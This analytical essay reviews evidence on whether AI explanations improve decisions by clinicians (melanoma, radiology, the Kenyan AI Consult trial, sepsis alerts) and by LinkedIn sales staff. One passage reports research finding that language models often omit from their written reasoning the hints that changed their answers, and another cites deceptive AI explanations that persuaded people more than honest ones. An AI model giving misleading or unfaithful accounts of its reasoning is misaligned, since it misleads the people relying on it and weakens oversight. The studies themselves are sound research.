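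The model's estimate cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3, a further drop that could easily be chance. Six of the ten clinicians did better with the explanation, two of them by about seven days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second clinician wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's opinion, and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

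None of the factors Nicolson and colleagues examined, including age, clinical experience and attitudes to AI, predicted in advance which clinicians would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful did tend to improve (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error), so ratings were more informative here than in the 2023 experiment with intensive-care doctors.

Some of the variation is probably noise. A clinician who did badly in the second stage would tend to improve in the third anyway, and the third stage always came last, so practice may have helped too. To measure how much people vary without explanations, the researchers would have needed another group to do the second stage twice. Practice may also explain why confidence rose slightly in the third stage even though trust and reliance did not.

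A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found similarly mixed results. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, but only 34 of them improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. Other studies have found almost no average benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it covered at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with heatmaps as well.

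Employers could respond to this variation by letting clinicians switch explanations off, but the Oxford group warns against assuming that everyone needs a personal version. The explanations may have confused some people because they did not match how clinicians reason, and a better format or training might help most of those people.

### What a rise in acceptance proves

Many studies don't check whether clinicians end up making better decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports on 63 surgeons and physicians who made decisions about ordering blood products before surgery. They answered, saw the system's advice and answered again. The advice was a bare result, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical terms. Acceptance was highest with the clinical interpretation. Senior doctors moved about 34% of the way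 from their own answer to the system's with the bare result, 57% with SHAP and 73% with the clinical interpretation.

This shows that the wording affected decisions, but not that it improved them. Suppose a doctor would order two units of blood and the system recommends six. Moving 34% of the way toward the recommendation gives an order of about 3.4 units, and moving 73% gives about 4.9. The clinical interpretation prevents a shortage if the patient needs five units, but the same rise in acceptance turns a nearly correct order into one almost two units too large if the patient needs three.

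The researchers also measured trust, satisfaction and usability, all of which correlated with acceptance, but none of these shows whether the advice was good. A follow-up could compare the advice with how much blood patients received in past operations, although this is an imperfect standard because surgeons sometimes transfuse more than necessary.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the system gave the correct diagnosis, which its authors acknowledge as a limitation. When the advice is always right, a gain in accuracy can't show whether explanations improved clinicians' judgement or just persuaded them to follow the advice.

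### Why wrong explanations convince people

Written explanations can persuade clinicians when the model is wrong partly because prose is easy to follow. Readers have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar images themselves, but a written rationale gives them a finished argument. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two methods of explaining a prediction. The participants, who were medical students and members of the public, trusted one method more and felt they understood it better. Most of that preference disappeared when the researchers compared explanations in the same format, so it was mainly a preference for text over charts.

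Having a written explanation may matter more than how good it is. Three dermatologists rated the explanations in the skin study for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right, lay people gained about 12 points more from low-quality written rationales than from low-quality heatmaps. Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague claim fits almost any photograph, so a reader is unlikely to find a mismatch when looking for one.

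In one case, the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. Its rationale was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and lay people had learned about it in the tutorial, but harmless moles can be uneven too. A reader could see some unevenness in the photograph and feel that they had verified the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely included invented signs and more often relied on real criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly.

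The form of an explanation can also sway physicians. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three saw either a single diagnosis from GPT-4, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list of five adopted it in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80% if the explanation was wrong too. Those with a single diagnosis adopted it in 25% and 31% of cases, respectively. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, which could account for some of the gap. A list of alternatives may also reassure doctors that the system has already considered other possibilities.

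The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above radiologists working alone and 7.2 above the group given a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures on wrong advice don't support this, because the step-by-step group adopted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, about as often as the single-diagnosis group.

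Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the group with the fullest explanations received slightly better diagnoses. When the researchers looked only at cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, participants' accuracy was about 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with a single diagnosis, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Another of their analyses, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The explanations may therefore have helped, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

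The clearest evidence that explanations make wrong answers more persuasive comes from outside medicine. In an experiment that Danry and colleagues reported in 2025, about 1,200 people judged whether news headlines were true. An AI that gave a deceptive explanation for a wrong verdict changed their beliefs more than one that gave only the wrong verdict, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People were less convinced when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. This offers some hope that training could help people resist misleading explanations, though many misleading medical rationales are logical but get a fact wrong or give it too much or too little weight.

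Explanations for wrong predictions can occasionally help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, lay people who first answered wrongly sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation for a prediction that was also wrong. The explanation presumably drew their attention to something useful in the report. This is less likely to happen when an explanation includes only evidence for the model's prediction.

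### Rationales that don't describe the model

The written rationales in the skin study could not have revealed why the model made a mistake. One model diagnosed the photograph, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V wrote explanations for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. It had no access to the first model's calculations, so it could argue for a diagnosis but not report how the model had reached it. If a ruler or a hair in the photograph had influenced the diagnosis, GPT-4V could still have written about borders and colour.

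Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that an explanation can mislead people even when it accurately reproduces a model's predictions. They built a bail model that used race and gender, then produced explanations that replaced those two inputs with correlated ones. People with legal training were far more willing to trust the model when shown these explanations than when shown that it used race and gender. Because the explanations predicted the model's output well, a standard check of their accuracy would not have revealed the omission.

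A language model that explains its own answer can have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be different. In a hospital, the hint might be a colleague's note in the record saying "probably pneumonia". A model could adopt that opinion and then write a rationale about the X-ray, and a doctor would take this as independent support for the diagnosis when the model had only repeated the note.

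More faithful explanations would not solve the whole problem. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment showed what the biased model was using, but most of the damage from its bias remained. A faithful explanation can reveal a flaw that an unfaithful one would conceal, but it helps only if the clinician can recognise the flaw and knows what to do about it.

### When persuasion is good for patients

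If a model is much better than the clinician, persuading the clinician to follow it will usually help patients. The Oxford model's average error was 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 for clinicians who had its estimates and explanations, so they would have done better by copying it. The physicians in the skin study also failed to rank many correct predictions first. In both cases, under-reliance was the larger problem, and a more persuasive explanation could have improved the results.

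This argument depends on how accurate the model is for the patients clinicians will see. The physicians' model was right on about 79% of photographs in the experiment because the researchers chose the photographs to produce roughly that figure. On its own test set, the model's balanced accuracy for the four main diseases was only about 48%. Clinicians who trusted it because of the experiment would have been badly misled in practice. The lay people's model did not have this problem, since its 83% accuracy in the experiment was close to its normal performance.

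A model's errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 80 but only 40% of older ones, who make up 15% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%. If clinicians responded to written rationales as lay people did in the skin study, the rationales would raise clinicians' accuracy by about 2.8 points overall, compared with showing the prediction alone. Accuracy would rise by 3.7 points for younger patients but fall by 2 points for older ones, and a hospital that looked only at the overall figure would miss that fall.

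Explanations that persuade clinicians to accept a model's errors also remove a way of finding those errors. If clinicians often override a model for patients over 80, somebody may investigate and discover the bias. But if fluent explanations persuade them to accept its outputs, there are no overrides to prompt an investigation, and the bias remains.

Explanations also don't reliably persuade clinicians. In the Oxford study, average agreement with the model was 70% without explanations and 73% with them. One sonographer, who had agreed with the model on every image in both stages, wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. Hospitals could provide that proof by showing how often the model has been right for patients like the one being treated, which would also help clinicians decide when to follow it.

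## Patient outcomes after clinical systems are deployed

Experiments with photographs and X-rays can show whether clinicians make better decisions, but those decisions don't affect any patient's care. Some hospitals and clinics have measured what happened to patients after clinicians began receiving a model's advice in their ordinary work. A language model in Kenya and a sepsis alert in the United States both gave reasons with their advice, but neither study had a comparison group that got the same advice without the reasons, so they can't isolate the effect of the explanation. They do show the extent to which better decisions improve patient outcomes.

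### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. The tool then returns a green, yellow or red signal, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Officers can disregard any of this advice.

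In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 officers and gave 52 of them the tool. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would also apply it to patients seen without the tool. The main analysis covers 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025.

Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated the care. When officers had the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes.

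Patients did not clearly do better with the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 in the control group (2.0%). Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

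The raw figures favor the control group and the adjusted figures favor the tool, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the tool group's patients and 401 of the control group's, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the tool was used most, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but any evidence of a benefit depends on it.

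Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take over 30,000 patients, by a rough calculation using the trial's assumptions. The results make a large short-term benefit unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

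The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Penda had given AI Consult to about half its officers in an earlier rollout that ended four days before the trial began, so many of the control officers had probably used it. Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits the tool with prompting her to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed and treated. She says the child would otherwise have gone home. If so, the child might well have seemed no worse after 14 days.

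### What coaching added

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier rollout. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers at each of 15 clinics, and the analysis covers 39,849 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

In the first month, February 2025, officers had some training but largely ignored the tool. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which was 35–40% among officers with the tool and about the same in the control group, where the software recorded alerts but did not display them. From March, Penda promoted the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limitations and coached others individually. Managers contacted officers who left alerts unresolved and showed each officer how they ranked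 against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then looked for errors in a sample of the records. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the tool group than in the control group.

| Type of error | First month | During the campaign |
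|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Tests ordered | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with much of the improvement. But Penda randomised only access to the tool, and every officer who had the tool also received the coaching. The control group helps to rule out causes that affected everyone, such as seasonal changes in illness, but not changes in the tool itself. Early on, the software was slow and red alerts did not always appear. During February, Penda fixed both problems and adjusted which mistakes triggered an alert. Officers had also had another month of practice by the time the campaign began.

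The differences between the two periods are uncertain too. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives p-values of about 0.04 for history-taking, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis. The fall in unresolved alerts is stronger evidence that officers changed their behaviour, though they could also clear some alerts by writing fuller notes. Notes did get longer, and the physicians who counted errors relied only on the notes.

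Even if the campaign caused the whole improvement, nobody can tell whether officers understood the tool better or just felt more pressure to use it. Explaining the tool's limitations could help officers judge which alerts to follow. Ranking officers by unresolved alerts rewards them for acting on every alert, even incorrect ones. The training sessions also used cases in which an officer had followed a red alert and improved the patient's care. Officers can learn from such cases when to follow an alert, but not when to reject one.

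Encouraging compliance was probably still a good policy at Penda. Experts in the later trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The same campaign could have done harm with a less reliable model.

To separate the two effects, an employer could give everyone the tool, teach a random half of users when the tool tends to be wrong, and show a separately drawn random half their ranking. Researchers could then count how often each group followed good and bad alerts. Feedback to clinicians is fairly easy to randomise. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial that did so with 66 emergency physicians in San Diego.

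There is some evidence that officers learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. The written rationales may have taught officers what to look for, but a red signal next to the treatment plan, without a rationale, might have taught them much the same thing.

### Sepsis alerts and the patients whose doctors responded

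Sepsis was an early test of whether a deployed model could save lives, because patients do better when they get antibiotics quickly. TREWS, an alert developed at Johns Hopkins, monitored patients at five American hospitals from 2018 to 2020. When it flagged a patient, it prompted a clinician to confirm or dismiss the diagnosis. As a simple form of feature attribution, its screen listed the patient's measurements and starred those that had contributed most to the alert.

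*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that adjusted mortality among 6,877 patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The review notes that other differences between patients may explain some of this gap, because clinicians' responses were not randomised.

Clinicians at these hospitals were more likely to dismiss an alert during evening and night shifts, and when the patient lacked the usual signs of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. Any of these could affect survival regardless of the alert. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sepsis patients have obvious signs and 10% of them die, while the other 400 have a confusing illness and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Mortality will be 12.5%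 among patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed and 16.7% among the rest, even if prompt confirmation has no effect on survival.

Unlike this example, the TREWS analysis adjusted for differences in the patients' records, so the problem was probably smaller there. But a record may not show that a patient looked very ill or that an experienced nurse was at the bedside. Also, a doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm an alert quickly but would have ordered antibiotics without it.

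Several newer studies compare periods or groups of patients with and without an alert, which avoids sorting patients by how their doctors responded.

- *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert across 18 studies.
- *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes an alert for nurses whose introduction was followed by a fall of 1.9 percentage points in sepsis deaths.
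- ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative fall in hospital mortality among flagged patients.

Hospitals often improve other parts of their sepsis care when they install an alert, so these associations may exaggerate its effect. An alert can also make sepsis mortality look lower by leading staff to diagnose milder cases.

Randomised trials are more persuasive. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, includes two. In one, with 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. In the other, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60%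 to 68%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, but staff there were already quick, so the alert had less room to help.

The largest trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced an alert on 45 Saudi wards in random order, five wards every two months. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15%. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs, a rule that any nurse could apply by hand. According to NEJM's summary, ward staff also received training and were expected to acknowledge each alert. An interpretable model can therefore be part of a programme that saves lives, but the trial can't show whether staff needed to understand the rule.

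### How the need for explanations changes with experience

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one hospital. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked whether each measurement had crossed a threshold. The clinicians did not expect knowing its reasoning for a particular patient to change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the starred measurements.

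The clinicians' trust in the alert came instead from seeing how it behaved with different patients, from colleagues' recommendations and, for some, from reading how the developers had validated it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study looked like their own, which is a useful way to judge when a model might fail.

At clinicians' request, the developers also held alerts back until the patient showed measurable signs of organ trouble, so that a doctor could confirm them by examining the patient. Doctors got somewhat less early warning as a result. Sepsis forecasts are normally hard to verify, but the delay made these alerts more like the circuit-board heatmaps, which workers could check for themselves.

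Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). They concluded that explanations are critical for establishing initial trust, especially in complex or unfamiliar cases, but matter less as staff become familiar with a tool and learn how useful it is.

That fits what the TREWS users said, but none of the Australian clinicians had used an AI tool of this kind at work. They saw only a prototype, in the last part of an interview of at most an hour, so they were mostly predicting how their needs would change. The TREWS users were interviewed after months of use, and the interviews did not record what they had wanted at the start. To test the idea, a hospital could show everyone explanations for the first few months, then remove them for a random half of staff and see whether decisions got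 worse.

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two conflicting sets of reasons for the same alert, produced by different methods. The conflict did not trouble participants much, provided that the alert was accurate, as it always was in the prototype. On a ward, clinicians have to decide what to do before they know whether an alert is accurate, so conflicting reasons might be a useful warning.

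Familiarity with a model is a good substitute for explanation only while the model keeps behaving as it used to. If a hospital updates the software or begins to admit different patients, staff may keep trusting a track record that no longer applies. Doctors may also never learn to recognise rare errors. If a model is wrong about one patient in 200 and a doctor sees three alerts a week, the doctor will meet such an error less than once a year on average.

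Staff like to be taught about a model before they use it. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, clinicians asked to learn how the model was developed and which factors it used to make predictions. Those who already had some education or experience of this kind had a much better opinion of such tools, but this may be because people who like the tools are more likely to seek out training.

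### Which features go with success

Researchers have long compared successful and unsuccessful decision-support systems, many of which used simple rules, and two analyses in the BMJ are still influential. In 2005, Kawamoto and colleagues found that systems improved practice more often when advice appeared automatically during ordinary work, at the time and place of the decision, and recommended an action rather than just giving an assessment. In 2013, Roshanov and colleagues compared 162 randomised trials and found that systems succeeded more often if they required clinicians to give a reason for overriding the advice, although the estimate was very imprecise.

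Asking clinicians why they override a system's advice is different from explaining the advice to them. It might make them think harder before rejecting good advice, but it also makes every override more work, including the correct ones. Roshanov and colleagues also found more successes when a system's developers ran the trial, perhaps because they installed it more carefully or judged it more favorably. Both analyses compare trials that differed in many ways, so they can only suggest which features matter.

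The evidence for explanations from AI systems is less encouraging. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies. They found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may lead them to trust incorrect recommendations, which can make the clinician and the AI perform worse together. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than beginners, though the studies disagreed on this. They recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust.

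### Where the chain breaks

Clinicians sometimes don't read the advice. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Even after Penda made the feedback automatic, an infant with low oxygen died in the first month of the rollout despite several red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer had seen them. One remedy is to send the warning to someone who will act on it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that called the hospital's emergency team automatically. Deaths were lower after the hospital introduced it. An explanation would have added nothing at that step, because the team came whether or not anyone on the ward was convinced.

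More often, officers had the advice but did not fully act on it. Experts in the Kenyan trial reviewed how officers responded to the 1,000 red alerts and whether those responses were justified.

| What the officer did | Alerts | Decision justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

In these cases, under-reliance was a much larger problem than over-reliance. The officers already had a written rationale for every alert, though a more convincing explanation could have helped. Some may have had good but unrecorded reasons for not following an alert, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep pills down.

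Patients may also receive no further care after a correct diagnosis. Officers in the Kenyan trial newly diagnosed 285 adults with high blood pressure, and only 59 of them (21%) started treatment. They identified about 3,000 people as at risk of diabetes and tested about 5% of them. Neither rate was higher with the tool. The trial did not establish whether the main obstacle was cost, a missing drug, a planned second visit or the patient's wishes. Giving the officer a better explanation would not remove most of these obstacles.

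Most patients in primary care get better even after a mistake. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. The tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about four failures per 1,000 visits, which is close to the trial's best estimate and too few for the trial to detect. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on them.

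More common outcomes are easier to count but can be misleading. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because many patients had come expecting a prescription. If an explanation persuaded officers to stop giving unnecessary antibiotics, more patients might go to another clinic, and counting those visits as failures would make it look as if care had got worse.

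## Sales staff, revenue and customers

LinkedIn has run two randomised tests of explained predictions that measured customer spending. Sales were higher with the explained predictions, but neither test had a group that saw the predictions without explanations, so the increase can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

### How LinkedIn turned attributions into sentences

LinkedIn's sales scores were first explained by lists of weighted input names, such as "job_view_s4: 0.013", which meant little to sales representatives. CrystalCandle, software by Yang and colleagues, turns these lists into sentences. Data scientists first write a table that gives every input a readable name and groups related inputs. For example, job_view_s3 and job_view_s4 (views two months ago and last month) both belong to "views per job". The software then fills each group's template with the customer's figures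 to produce sentences such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."

A sentence ranks as high as its most heavily weighted input. When two sentences largely overlap, such as those on views per job and viewers per job, the software can drop the lower-ranked one.

Turning the model's inputs into a sentence can obscure what drove the prediction. In the published example, last month's views were among the top inputs, but the earlier month's were not. The prediction may have depended on the level of 300 views rather than the rise that the sentence emphasizes. If another customer's views had fallen from 400 to 300, the model might have given last month's views similar weight, and the representative would have read about a 25% drop as a reason to expect a sale.

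Yang and colleagues also designed the software to pick out the strongest signals in favour of the model's recommendation. As in the job centres, staff therefore mostly see evidence that supports the recommendation.

The sentences are useful for more than judging a score. Cyprus Mail reported in 2022 that representatives used the explanations to direct clients to training and support, and a LinkedIn director said they helped staff handle conversations with prospects. A representative who knows that a customer's job posts are getting more views can mention this to open the call. The explanation could raise sales even if representatives got no better at telling good scores from bad ones.

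### The test of explained alerts

LinkedIn tested CrystalCandle by randomly splitting each sales representative's accounts into two groups. For three months, representatives were shown alerts with explanations for eligible accounts in one group and no alerts for the other. LinkedIn ran this test for two products, job slots and Recruiter (a tool for finding and contacting candidates).

| Product and measure | Explained alerts | No alerts | p-value |
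|---|---|---|---|
| Job slots, upsell rate | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.084 |
| Job slots, average spend per account | $65,733 | $32,626 | 0.074 |
| Recruiter, upsell rate | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.214 |
| Recruiter, average spend per account | $25,863 | $2,908 | 0.071 |

All four differences favour the alerts, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level. The Recruiter test also took place during the pandemic, when hiring freezes kept most customers from buying more.

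Spend on job slots doubled, but the upsell rate rose by only about a fifth, so a few very large contracts may have produced much of the difference. The published p-value is 0.074, but the standard errors given for the two averages imply one far below 0.001. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers used a calculation they don't describe.

The upsell rate could also mislead, because the alerts may have affected how many sales opportunities representatives opened. The rate is the share of those opportunities that ended in an upsell. Suppose representatives handle two equal groups of accounts. Without alerts, they open 200 opportunities and 28 end in an upsell, a rate of 14%. With alerts, they open only the 100 most promising and 17 end in an upsell. The rate rises to 17%, but LinkedIn makes 11 fewer upsells.

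It is also unclear how many explanations representatives read, because they had to click through to see them. Over a separate three-month period, staff in the division that sells recruiting products clicked on 2.3% of the explained alerts they were shown. The same alert may have appeared several times before somebody clicked on it, so staff could have opened explanations for a larger share of accounts. Even so, much of any effect may have come from the alert itself rather than the explanation.

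### The test of Account Prioritizer

*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a later tool called Account Prioritizer, which ranks a representative's existing customers by how much their spending is likely to rise or fall at renewal. Representatives can hover over an icon next to the score to see CrystalCandle's sentences.

For six months, representatives saw scores and explanations for a random half of their accounts and neither for the other half. Each group had about 4,500 accounts. LinkedIn divided each account's renewal bookings by its renewal target. The average ratio was 8.08% higher for accounts with scores and explanations.

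The analysis covers only representatives who opened the tool at least once. The same people handled both groups of accounts, so this restriction doesn't bias the comparison, but the result may not apply to representatives who never opened the tool. Jena and colleagues report no p-value or confidence interval, so readers can't tell how easily chance could have produced the difference.

This average also gives small accounts the same weight as large ones, so an 8% rise in it doesn't necessarily mean 8% more revenue. If one customer with a $10,000 target renews at 116% of it and another with a $1 million target renews at 100%, the average is 8% above target, but total revenue is only 0.16% above.

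Cyprus Mail reported an 8% boost to subscription revenue from software that explains its predictions, apparently referring to the same result. According to the article, LinkedIn introduced scores without explanations in 2020, but sales staff were unsure how to use them, and it added explanations in July 2021. A comparison of those two versions would have been better evidence of the effect of explanations, though other changes over the same period could have affected it.

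### Larger figures from weaker comparisons

Jena and colleagues also report a 20.4% difference from a separate, non-randomised study. They compared 280 representatives who had become regular users of the tool with 596 who still used it only occasionally, matching the groups on account size, region, length of service and other factors. But representatives who start using a sales tool regularly may also have become more ambitious, or have more promising renewals to prepare for. Both groups had access to the explanations, so this comparison can't isolate their effect either.

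*Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (Zhao, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger improvement from LinkedIn's next system, 59.96% in a similar measure of bookings against targets. The study compared accounts in North America, where representatives had the system, with matched accounts elsewhere, where they didn't. By the published formula, the percentage is relative to the change in the comparison group, not its level. If bookings rose by 5 percentage points of target in the comparison group and 8 in North America, the formula would give 60%.

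The new system fixes one weakness of the earlier scores, which predicted who would buy but not whom a call would persuade. Suppose one customer has an 85% chance of buying without a call and 87% with one, while another has a 30% chance without a call and 45% with one. A representative who follows the purchase score will call the first customer, though calling the second is worth more if the two orders are the same size. The new system estimates how much a call would change each customer's chance of buying, so staff who follow it should waste less time on customers who would have bought anyway.

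Other parts of the design may encourage compliance. The software learns which action to suggest partly from whether staff click on a notification or dismiss it, so it can learn to make suggestions that appeal to them even if sales don't improve. A language model now writes the explanations and adds interpretations, for example that a rise in one metric "suggests a high demand for qualified candidates". That interpretation may be true, but it didn't come from the prediction model, and a representative could easily assume it did.

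### Effort moved from one account to another

Both randomised tests split accounts within each representative's book. Jena and colleagues chose this design partly because giving scores to only some representatives could have affected their colleagues' pay. But representatives have limited time, so working on one account leaves less time for the others.

Suppose a representative has 20 equally large customers, spends five hours on each, and renews them all at 100% of target. An extra hour on a customer adds 4 percentage points, and an hour less takes away 4. The representative then sees scores and explanations for ten of the customers, and spends six hours on each of those ten and four on each of the others. The ten with scores renew at 104% of target and the rest at 96%. The test would show an improvement of 8.3%, close to LinkedIn's result, even though total revenue hasn't changed.

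LinkedIn told representatives that accounts without scores still offered opportunities, which may have limited how much time they shifted to accounts with scores. Such a shift could still raise total sales if the time went to customers who respond more to it, but the test would overstate the gain if sales to the other accounts fell. The test could also understate the gain if representatives learned from the explanations which signs to look for and applied this to accounts without scores.

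Researchers could test whether sales representatives shift effort from accounts without scores to accounts with them by giving some representatives scores for a quarter of their accounts and others scores for three-quarters. If effort shifts, accounts without scores should do worse in the second group.

### The missing third arm

To isolate the effect of the explanations, LinkedIn would need to randomly assign sales representatives to three groups: no scores, scores alone, and scores with explanations. It should count sales across all of each representative's accounts, so that moving effort between accounts would not look like a gain.

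A fourth group of representatives could see the score alongside randomly chosen sentences about the customer. If they sold as much as the representatives who saw real explanations, the benefit would come from having facts to talk about rather than from knowing what influenced the model.

The trial would need to be large. Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of accounts required, so if 4,500 accounts per group were just enough to detect an 8% difference, detecting a 2% difference would take about 72,000 per group. Randomising representatives instead of accounts would require even more accounts. But LinkedIn has enough, since its explained recommendations already covered more than three million accounts by the end of 2020.

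Zhao and colleagues give several reasons for not testing their system in a randomised trial, including lost sales, urgent revenue goals and unfair sales quotas. These are reasons not to withhold the whole tool, but they apply much less to a trial in which everyone gets the recommendation and only some people see the written explanation below it.

### What recommendations can do without reasons

An experiment at a US metals retailer suggests that price recommendations can raise profits even when they come with almost no explanation. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with 17 salespeople who set a price for each order. The company had no price list because metal costs changed and many orders were cut to size.

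The researchers used each salesperson's past decisions to build a model of that person's pricing. The model estimated what the salesperson would usually charge, rather than the most profitable price, and this removed some of the day-to-day variation.

During the experiment, salespeople first entered their own price. For a random 60% of quotes, they then received an email with the model's price, which they could accept, edit or ignore. For the rest, they got a similar email without the model's price, which provided a fair comparison because any prompt to take a second look might improve a price. The only explanation, given in a phrase, was that the recommended price was based on their previous decisions.

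Over eight working days and 2,075 quotes, average gross profit per product line was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it (p = 0.033). Customers accepted 50% of lines with the recommendation and 43% without it. Profit per accepted line was about the same either way, so the gain came from customers accepting more lines.

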